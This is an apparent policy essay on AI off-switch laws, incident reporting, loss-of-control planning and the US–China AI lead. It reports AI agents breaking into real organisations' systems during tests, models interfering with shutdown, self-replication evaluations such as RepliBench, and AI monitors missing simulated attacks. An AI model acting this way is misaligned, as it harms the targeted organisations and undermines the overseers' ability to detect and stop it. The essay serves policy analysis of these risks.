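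Gates's argument is strong when applied to misuse. A terrorist using a hosted model may look like any other customer until he has the information he needs, and switching off the model afterwards will not take it away. Records might reveal a suspicious pattern of use earlier or help the police find him. Gates thinks an off-switch would not be enough, but he does not oppose one. EURweb's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause a Billion Deaths* quotes him as saying, "I would never want to say I'm against a kill switch."

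Mandatory monitoring has some of the same limits as an off-switch. A developer can record how people use its hosted model, but not how they use a downloaded copy. Someone planning a biological attack could therefore avoid both measures by using a downloaded copy, if they had enough computing power to run it.

Gates's technical claim is also only partly true after this summer. OpenAI's agents did seize computers when they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. But the models directing the agents stayed on machines OpenAI controlled, so the company could still stop them. Gates would be wrong about shutdown if a model could get its own weights running elsewhere and keep them running. Researchers have tested parts of that ability, and have also found that models in tests sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down.

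### How close are models to copying themselves?

AISI measures the component skills of self-replication with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

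These figures come from simplified tests, so they do not show that a model had a 60% chance of escaping. A real attempt would require a model to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model might be able to try again. AISI found that models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

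AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. But its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5.

A newer experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested replication from start to finish. The group told several models, including GPT-5.4, to copy themselves to another computer in a controlled network, and some succeeded. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, said the network contained deliberate weaknesses and that even moderate monitoring would make a real company's network much harder to cross. He added that a transfer of perhaps 100 gigabytes would stand out, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

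In October Anthropic reportedly warned that models were close to copying themselves onto new hardware and continuing to run without human help. The source is a personal blog post, *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026), so the account deserves less weight than AISI's measurements.

On this evidence, Gates is probably still right that developers can shut down today's models. This supports putting monitoring first, but it is a weak reason to postpone the off-switch. Congress may take a year or more to pass a law, and companies would then need time to comply, so the law would apply to models much more capable than the ones AISI tested.

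### How soon would anyone notice?

DHS cannot order a company to stop a model until someone has noticed a problem, traced it to that model and told the department. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the compromise began. By then its staff were already stopping the test runs, so an order could have added little.

AISI had its own incident that month while testing the hacking skills of seven models between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 28 July, its security team spotted unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI found that agents in 10 of 122 test runs had acted without permission against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents may have been active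 for up to three days before that, so detection probably accounted for most of the delay in stopping them.

Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its past tests, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

The House bill's 15-day reporting deadline is very long by comparison. Because the period starts only when the company learns of the incident, OpenAI could have reported the attack as late as 24 days after it began. Congress could require a brief warning within a day and keep the 15-day deadline for a full account. It set a 72-hour limit for reports to CISA in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

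Faster reports will not help if nobody has noticed the incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, Axios reports. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design a system to catch a known attack than a new one. Anthropic ran ten trials of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught in all ten trials.

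Monitoring may also become less reliable. Developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. This is a problem for Gates's proposal, and it would also weaken an off-switch, because the people in charge of the switch would learn of incidents later.

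Even after someone notices a problem, officials have to decide whether it is serious enough to justify an order. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any sign of loss of control, even in research or testing, so this summer's incidents already put the world above Level 0. A shared scale could help DHS and developers compare incidents quickly, if they agree in advance what each level requires them to do.

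### The harm a shutdown can do

The damage from a shutdown depends on what customers use the model for. A hospital that uses it to draft letters can go back to typing them. If the hospital uses the model to decide which scans a doctor should read first, urgent cases may wait in the ordinary queue until staff notice the failure.

A bank could have more trouble if an agent stops halfway through a task. The agent might have sold one investment without buying its replacement, and an employee would have to work out what it had completed. This kind of use seems to be growing. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents make transactions as well as read information.

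If DHS shuts down a frontier model because an agent running on it is attacking companies, the victims' security teams could lose their best tool for analysing the attack when they may need it most. Hugging Face avoided this kind of dependence in July by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Giella reports that a series of outages in November disrupted email, air travel and banking. Officials said a cyberattack had not caused them, and they did not result from an AI shutdown. But they showed how many people can be affected when a widely used system fails, and an order to shut down a popular model could have similar effects.

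### Fallback models, throttling and notice

The simplest protection for a business is a second model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests keeping a backup system that takes over when the main model goes offline. The backup should not share the fault that caused the shutdown. Fable 5 could not safely have replaced Mythos 5, for example, because both ran on the same underlying model. An older version might be safe enough, but the business would need to test it beforehand because the same instructions can produce different results on different models.

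Backups can also fail if everyone needs them at once. If three equally large providers each use 80% of their computing capacity and one stops, dividing its customers evenly between the other two would require each to run at 120%. Hospitals and emergency services would therefore need an agreement in advance that gives them priority.

A developer could often avoid shutting a model down completely by restricting it in stages. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents, recommends graduated measures much like those H.R. 9917 would have CISA consider. The right measure depends on the danger. Halving a model's speed would inconvenience every customer and still leave an attacking agent running. Cutting off the model's access to outside tools could stop the agent while still letting a hospital use the model to summarise its records. If the developer no longer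 trusted its own controls, it would have to shut the model down completely.

Even short notice would help customers finish or cancel important tasks, but an agent attacking a power company could do more damage in that time. Congress could require developers to keep an emergency contact list for critical services and send an automatic warning as the shutdown begins. For less urgent orders, DHS could give those services a few hours to switch to their backups.

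### What an emergency plan requires

Most of the policy research on responding to a loss of control dates from 2025 and 2026. Laws and proposals such as California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already include duties to assess and reduce loss-of-control threats beforehand, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out. But a company could assess a threat carefully and still not know whom to contact if it occurred.

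Gruetzemacher argues that different incidents need different plans. Some losses of control are accidental, for example when many AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise them. He recommends handling these with automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. The circuit-breakers act before people have time to confer, and people can reset them soon afterwards. An AI system that deliberately works against its operators may adapt to each measure, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong steps, with officials authorising each one.

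OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems. This makes most sense for internal tests, where a false alarm would waste some of the company's research time. A false alarm in a public service could interrupt thousands of businesses, so a developer might reasonably let software cut off the suspicious agent automatically but leave a complete shutdown to a person.

RAND has also run exercises in which participants responded to an imaginary robot insurgency. They wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and more resilient infrastructure (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular exercises to test how staff pass a warning up to the people who can act on it.

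H.R. 9917 does not require drills, although they would be cheap to add. CISA could call a developer without warning and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority to stop a model. The developer could then turn off the model in one region during a quiet period, while a few hospitals and banks that had agreed to take part switched to their backups. The results would show whether the developer had missed any copies of the model and which customers could not cope without it.

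Such preparation could also make a necessary shutdown more likely, because Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise one if they know the harm will be manageable. He also warns against restoring a system before removing the threat, because the incident could begin again. A useful drill would therefore include the decision to restart the model and the evidence CISA would want first.

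## Why do some say that regulating AI would hand the lead to China?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that the United States is only slightly ahead of China, that rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and that falling behind would be worse than the dangers the rules address. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson made this case in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace.

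The argument that regulation would help China is strong against a long pause that binds only American developers, but much weaker against a legal requirement to keep an off-switch. Some politicians who make the argument support that requirement.

### The argument in five premises

At its strongest, the China argument runs like this:

1. The American lead is short, so a modest delay could end it.
2. Regulation slows American developers.
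3. China will not slow down in return.
4. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
5. Losing that advantage to China would be worse than the risks that regulation would reduce.

Evidence could confirm or refute the claims about the lead, the effect of regulation and China's behavior. The claim about a lasting advantage is a forecast, so nobody can check it yet. The final premise is largely a value judgment about whether a world shaped by the Chinese government would be worse than a higher risk of an AI disaster, so people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it.

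Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, makes this argument more fully than most. In *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, he writes that many Chinese companies have technology nearly equal to America's, and that AI will define economic growth for the next century. He adds that China already uses advanced computing for surveillance. He fears that if other countries build on Chinese technology, Beijing could use it as a "strategic chokehold", as it has with telecommunications equipment and critical minerals.

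Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said of the AI race that "the winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the committee in May 2025 that 78% of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and that whichever country's technology reaches them first will be hard to displace (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025, official hearing transcript).

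Many Democrats also want America to stay ahead. At the same hearing, Brian Schatz of Hawaii said the purpose of the race was to make American values prevail internationally. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at another hearing in June 2026, lawmakers of both parties supported keeping the lead. The parties disagree mainly about whether regulation would make America lose it.

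### From the 2025 hearing to the moratorium vote

Republican leaders used the argument well before this year's off-switch bills. In June 2024 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, criticised a Senate plan for AI legislation by asking, "Why would we want to cede ground to a country like China?" An unnamed source told Fox News that Republican lawmakers would not support new agencies or licensing requirements for AI (*'No consensus': House backs off of push for large-scale AI regulations*).

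At his hearing on 8 May 2025, Cruz contrasted the light rules of the early internet with Europe's "command and control policies" and asked how harmful it would be to require government approval for AI in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed that approval requirements would slow innovation.

Schatz replied that he didn't think any senator there was proposing European-style approval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no, although he worried that policy could easily go too far.

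The witnesses also complained about obstacles that had little to do with AI safety. When Senator Tim Sheehy asked what they needed from government to win, their answers included more electricians, broader AI education and an easier way to build large projects. Smith singled out a federal wetlands permit that often takes 18 to 24 months to get. None of them asked Sheehy for fewer AI safety rules, perhaps because few federal ones existed.

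Cruz then promoted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into that year's main budget bill. Supporters presented it as a way to help American firms compete with China, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. During negotiations, senators shortened it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money, The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

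That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Congress passed the budget bill without it, and Trump signed the bill on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

Most Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress could not block state protections before passing its own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Cruz blamed several opponents, including China, who he said had "hated the moratorium", Newser reported in *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

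The 99-1 vote is poor evidence that senators reject the China argument. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he could not save it. He and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, both claimed to be protecting the American lead. Cantwell said the result would let Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the committee's announcement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

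Later that month the administration made the argument official policy. In his opening message to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as Construction Dive reported. It also told the Office of Management and Budget to lead a search for regulations to revise or repeal, according to *Trump's plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

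In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a three-page outline for AI legislation that included overriding state laws. House Republican leaders promised to carry it out in order to win the race against China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Releases AI Regulation Framework to Congress* (2026). Some House Democrats responded with a bill to repeal the executive order against state AI regulation that Trump had issued in December.

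### What politicians said in September 2026

The argument was in the news again after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

The next day Trump said he wanted to keep America ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that the government could add guardrails but did not name any. By Monday he had hardened his position. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that only China was happy about what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

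Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). But he accepted the need for some guardrails and said AI companies were free to slow down if they wanted to.

Johnson's last point is hard to reconcile with the China argument. A six-month slowdown would give China the same six months whether companies chose it or Congress ordered it. He could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as China gets close, while Congress might take months to repeal a law.

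However, companies may be unable to slow down by themselves. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, says companies want Congress to act because a company that adopts guardrails alone could lose to a competitor that doesn't.

NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Scalise supported broad bans on state AI regulation. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a milder position, saying Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026).

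### Which rules would help China?

People who make the China argument often object to different kinds of rules.

Cruz comes close to opposing any federal rule. He told the hearing that regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", must not choke innovation or adoption, and he objected to government guidance on best practices. As evidence, he said the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50% larger. But he attributed virtually all of the difference to technology and shale energy, and light regulation of the internet doesn't explain the part due to shale.

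Business groups supported Cruz in less absolute terms that left room for modest rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber applauds Sen. Cruz for light touch approach to AI regulation* (2025), warned against "heavy-handed regulation". NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, said "overreaching government rules" would help foreign competitors.

Another version of the argument concerns conflicting state laws. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, says companies could not survive 50 different sets of rules, and Guthrie thinks a patchwork would give America's adversaries an opening. Daniel Cochrane, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, counters that Texas, Florida and Utah have led the effort to hold technology companies accountable while Congress did little, NEPM reports. Even if Cammack is right, her argument favors a single national standard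 and gives no reason to reject a federal off-switch law.

Many people who make this argument object mainly to licensing or pauses, which make developers wait. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) cites commercial drones as a warning. According to the article, American companies faced years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, whom the magazine interviewed, fears that the House bill could put American developers at a similar disadvantage because "American law does not govern Chinese systems".

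The drone comparison fits licensing better than it fits an off-switch. H.R. 9917 would not require developers to get permission to train or release a model, so they would not have to wait for official approval before selling one.

Guthrie draws the same distinction. On 8 October he argued against a pause because "China's not going to stop", but he supported requiring developers to keep a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu, speaking at the same event, also ruled out slowing AI development. In 2024 Jay Obernolte raised concerns about universal licensing and new agencies, and he now sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which includes emergency powers.

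### Would foreign customers avoid a model with an off-switch?

The off-switch in particular also faces a commercial objection. A bank in Poland might not want to depend on a model that Washington can turn off. Smith made a similar argument to senators in 2025, but about limits on AI chip exports. He said the limits were a sign to 120 countries, including Poland, that they could not necessarily count on American supply. In his written testimony, he added that countries need confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access" to AI services.

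Such a customer could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, worried at the hearing that developers in poorer countries might choose Chinese open models such as DeepSeek. The objection would be weaker if every alternative were a hosted service that Beijing could shut down.

The objection applies much more to the government's power than to the switch. Every customer of a hosted model already depends on a company that can cut off access, so Kennedy's bill would change little for the Polish bank. H.R. 9917 would change more, but the June suspension of Anthropic's models happened without such a law, so foreign customers already have reason to worry.

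A well-written statute might reassure foreign customers. It could limit shutdowns to serious incidents, stop officials from using export law to get around that limit, and require that customers get as much warning as safety allows. H.R. 9917 includes only the limit on shutdowns, and defines it loosely. As drafted, the bill would probably do little to restore trust, though it is unlikely to drive away many customers who stayed after June.

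### What happens if a premise fails?

The argument works only if every premise is at least partly true. An American rule would not help China catch up if China restrained its own developers to the same degree, or if the rule did not slow American companies down.

Some people in the industry think that certain rules speed up development. When Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards, three said yes, and Altman said standards could help but were not necessary. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said standards give everyone a common vocabulary, which lets companies move faster. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, told a House panel more broadly in September 2026 that effective governance does not slow innovation (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*).

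Opponents of regulation do not have to prove each premise beyond doubt. If Chinese dominance would be a catastrophe, even a modest chance that regulation would cause it is a reason for caution. But supporters of regulation can make the same argument about losing control of AI. Someone who takes an uncertain danger from China seriously because the harm would be enormous cannot consistently dismiss the danger from AI as speculative.

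A short lead is also hard to reconcile with a lasting advantage. If China is only months behind, its models will soon be able to do whatever American models can do today, and America's advantage will last only until then.

The historical examples given at the hearing show that early leaders often lose. Sheehy pointed out that Germans and Austrians led in nuclear energy and that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but that the United States won both races. Smith said that Western companies set the international standards for telecommunications equipment before Huawei overtook them with the help of Chinese subsidies, and he did not cite regulation as a factor.

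If AI systems began to build better successors quickly, a short lead could become a lasting one, because the country that started first might pull further ahead every month. Amodei says AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, but he gives this as a reason to slow down. Kennedy's worst case for losing control also begins with AI building better AI. An off-switch would therefore be most necessary under the same conditions that would make a small lead most valuable.

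### Cheap rules and costly rules

The argument that regulation would help China is weaker for rules that delay developers less. A year-long pause could use up a lead of several months, while a rule that requires a few days of engineering work from each developer would hardly affect it.

Suppose a rule lowered the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point and raised China's chance of taking the lead by two points. If nothing else mattered, opposing the rule would make sense only if the disaster would be less than twice as bad as losing the lead. If another rule gave the same protection but raised China's chance by only a tenth of a point, opposing it would likewise make sense only if the disaster would be less than a tenth as bad as losing the lead. These numbers are invented, but they show why an argument that justifies opposing a pause may not justify opposing an off-switch.

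Advocates can answer that rules that cost little at first tend to expand. Altman told senators in 2025 that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned how the world works. CISA's power to revise the thresholds in H.R. 9917 gives this worry some support. Congress could remove much of the risk by setting a minimum threshold in the law or making the law expire after a few years.

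Thierer also objects that companies would meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing on safety. He may be right, since an off-switch that passes inspection could still be a poor one. But if companies did only the minimum, the rule would slow them very little, so this objection weakens the claim that the rule would help China.

### Would winning protect the winner?

Building the most powerful AI system first is less valuable if the main danger is that people lose control of it. An American company might build one before any Chinese rival and find that it did not follow instructions. The United States could not rely on that system for a military advantage, and might be the first country it harmed.

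Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like "playing Russian roulette". Altman, whose company has a lot to gain from moving fast, wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Trump responds that winning would itself help address the risks. A lead could help, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and test a dangerous model, and has more influence over the safety rules that others adopt. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it when necessary. Someone who opposes every rule because it might slow development cannot also count on using the lead for safety.

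A better answer is that American restraint would not stop a Chinese company from losing control of its own system, and the damage could spread to the United States. Fitzpatrick believes that America can stay competitive with guardrails, but he warns that the outcome is "obvious" if its companies adopt them and China does not. This argument supports an agreement that binds both countries and is a strong objection to a long American pause. But it is a poor reason to leave American models without safeguards, because a Chinese accident would not make an American one less harmful, and the models that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company.

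Trump has also said that people are "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, safety rules would bring little benefit, and even a small drawback might outweigh it. But an advocate who expects AI to decide which country dominates the century is expecting it to be extraordinarily powerful. Someone can believe that AI will be that powerful and still easy to control, but that belief needs its own evidence, and this summer's break-ins count against it.

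## How large is the American lead, and what would a rule cost it?

The best American AI models are probably four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Estimates differ mainly because researchers measure different things. A duty to report incidents or keep an off-switch would shorten that lead very little, but a licensing system with long waits could eliminate it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

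Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated at the time, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its statistical method uses models' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

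DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because the agency committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding roughly steady.

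The next Chinese models came closer to the American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and about as skilled at hacking as an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, gives a similar result for hacking. In July, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attack less weight because it has few such simulations, and it says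 the results cannot be applied to other abilities.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seemed to close most of the remaining gap in July, when it ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In 41 other tasks, it never wrote an exploit that could run any program the attacker liked, while the leading American models did so in about 20. These early results come from only a few tests, but they suggest that a model can rank near the top overall and still lag in the skill that worries governments most.

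By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The gap seems to have widened further since. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A recent change to the index had slightly lowered the Chinese scores. The article estimates that the lag could reach nine months.

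### Why a gap between open and closed models is not a gap with China

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate compares open and closed models regardless of nationality, though people often quote such figures as China's lag behind the United States. OpenAI has published the weights of an American model, gpt-oss-120b, while Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service.

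The two gaps look alike now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If an American company published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the open-closed gap would disappear, but Chinese developers would not suddenly be better at building models. The open-closed gap is the right one for judging how soon criminals could download a model with a dangerous ability, but the national gap matters more for the argument that regulation would help China.

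The size of the gap also depends on how Epoch AI defines catching up. For each day of the period, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they counted a near tie as catching up. When they required the open model to score higher, the average gap grew from four months to six. Open models were also 8 points behind on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

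The lag is hard to measure partly because companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that matching a Chinese model to the American model scoring just above it understates the lag, while matching it to the one just below overstates it. The blogger prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

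Public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is, because some developers tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, though, which would exaggerate the difference. American developers also keep some of their best models private, as OpenAI did with the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer than any of these figures.

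Headlines about percentages are less useful, because a difference in scores does not translate directly into time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only three percentage points behind on that mathematics test because both models answered almost every question correctly, but it was eight months behind overall.

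| Measurement | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
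| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

### Chips, power, talent and copying

Regulation is only one influence on the lead, and so far probably a small one. The clearest American advantage is in chips. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion when running models. China can partly compensate by using more chips, if it can manufacture enough.

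Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of less computing. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored nearly as well, at 148 to GPT-5's 150. The ratio is rough because Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

China has the advantage in power, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. American developers often have to wait for grid connections and permits, as Microsoft's Brad Smith complained to senators in 2025. Faster permits for power lines could therefore do more for the American lead than repealing a reporting duty.

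**Talent** is harder to divide by country. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States. The June order against Anthropic barred foreign staff from the company's best models. A rule like that could damage American research much more than a duty to maintain an off-switch would.

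Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, helps a follower keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in September. Several of the Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than its overall ranking implied.

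If copying matters as much as Anthropic believes, part of China's progress depends on American progress. A rule that slowed American developers would then slow Chinese ones too, although by less.

### The dispute over selling chips to China

In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

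If Tencent's chips were all H200s and ran at 40% of their advertised speed, they would need about 13 days to perform as many operations as Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will remain dependent on American suppliers, and that the profits pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Events this autumn support the opponents. On 16 November, Commerce moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. By later that month, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. One company's delay is weak evidence, but it is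 consistent with a shortage of computing power.

Members of both parties now want to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have both supported including restrictions in the final bill. Support grew because of a scandal over the links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that Huang's testimony to two congressional hearings had done little to ease lawmakers' concerns.

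Johnson's position is consistent, since he opposes a moratorium on AI development and also wants to deny China chips. It is harder to defend selling China hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while opposing an off-switch law for fear of losing the lead. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, took Kimi K3's success as proof that America must not slow down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. K3's success could equally be an argument for tighter chip controls.

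### A one-time delay and a permanent slowdown

The effect of a rule on the lead depends on whether it delays each release or slows down the work itself.

Suppose American developers are four months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. A new rule makes American developers wait two weeks before releasing each model, but they keep building the next one while they wait. Every American model comes out two weeks later than it would have, so the lead falls from four months to three and a half. It stays there however many models they release, because the delays do not accumulate.

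A rule that slows the work itself has a different effect. If the lead is *L* months and American developers now progress at a fraction *r* of their old speed, then after *T* months the lead is

*L* − (1 − *r*)*T*

If the United States leads by 4 months and its progress slows to 90% of the old speed, its lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month. China catches up after 40 months.

| American progress under the rule | How long a 4-month lead lasts | How long an 8-month lead lasts |
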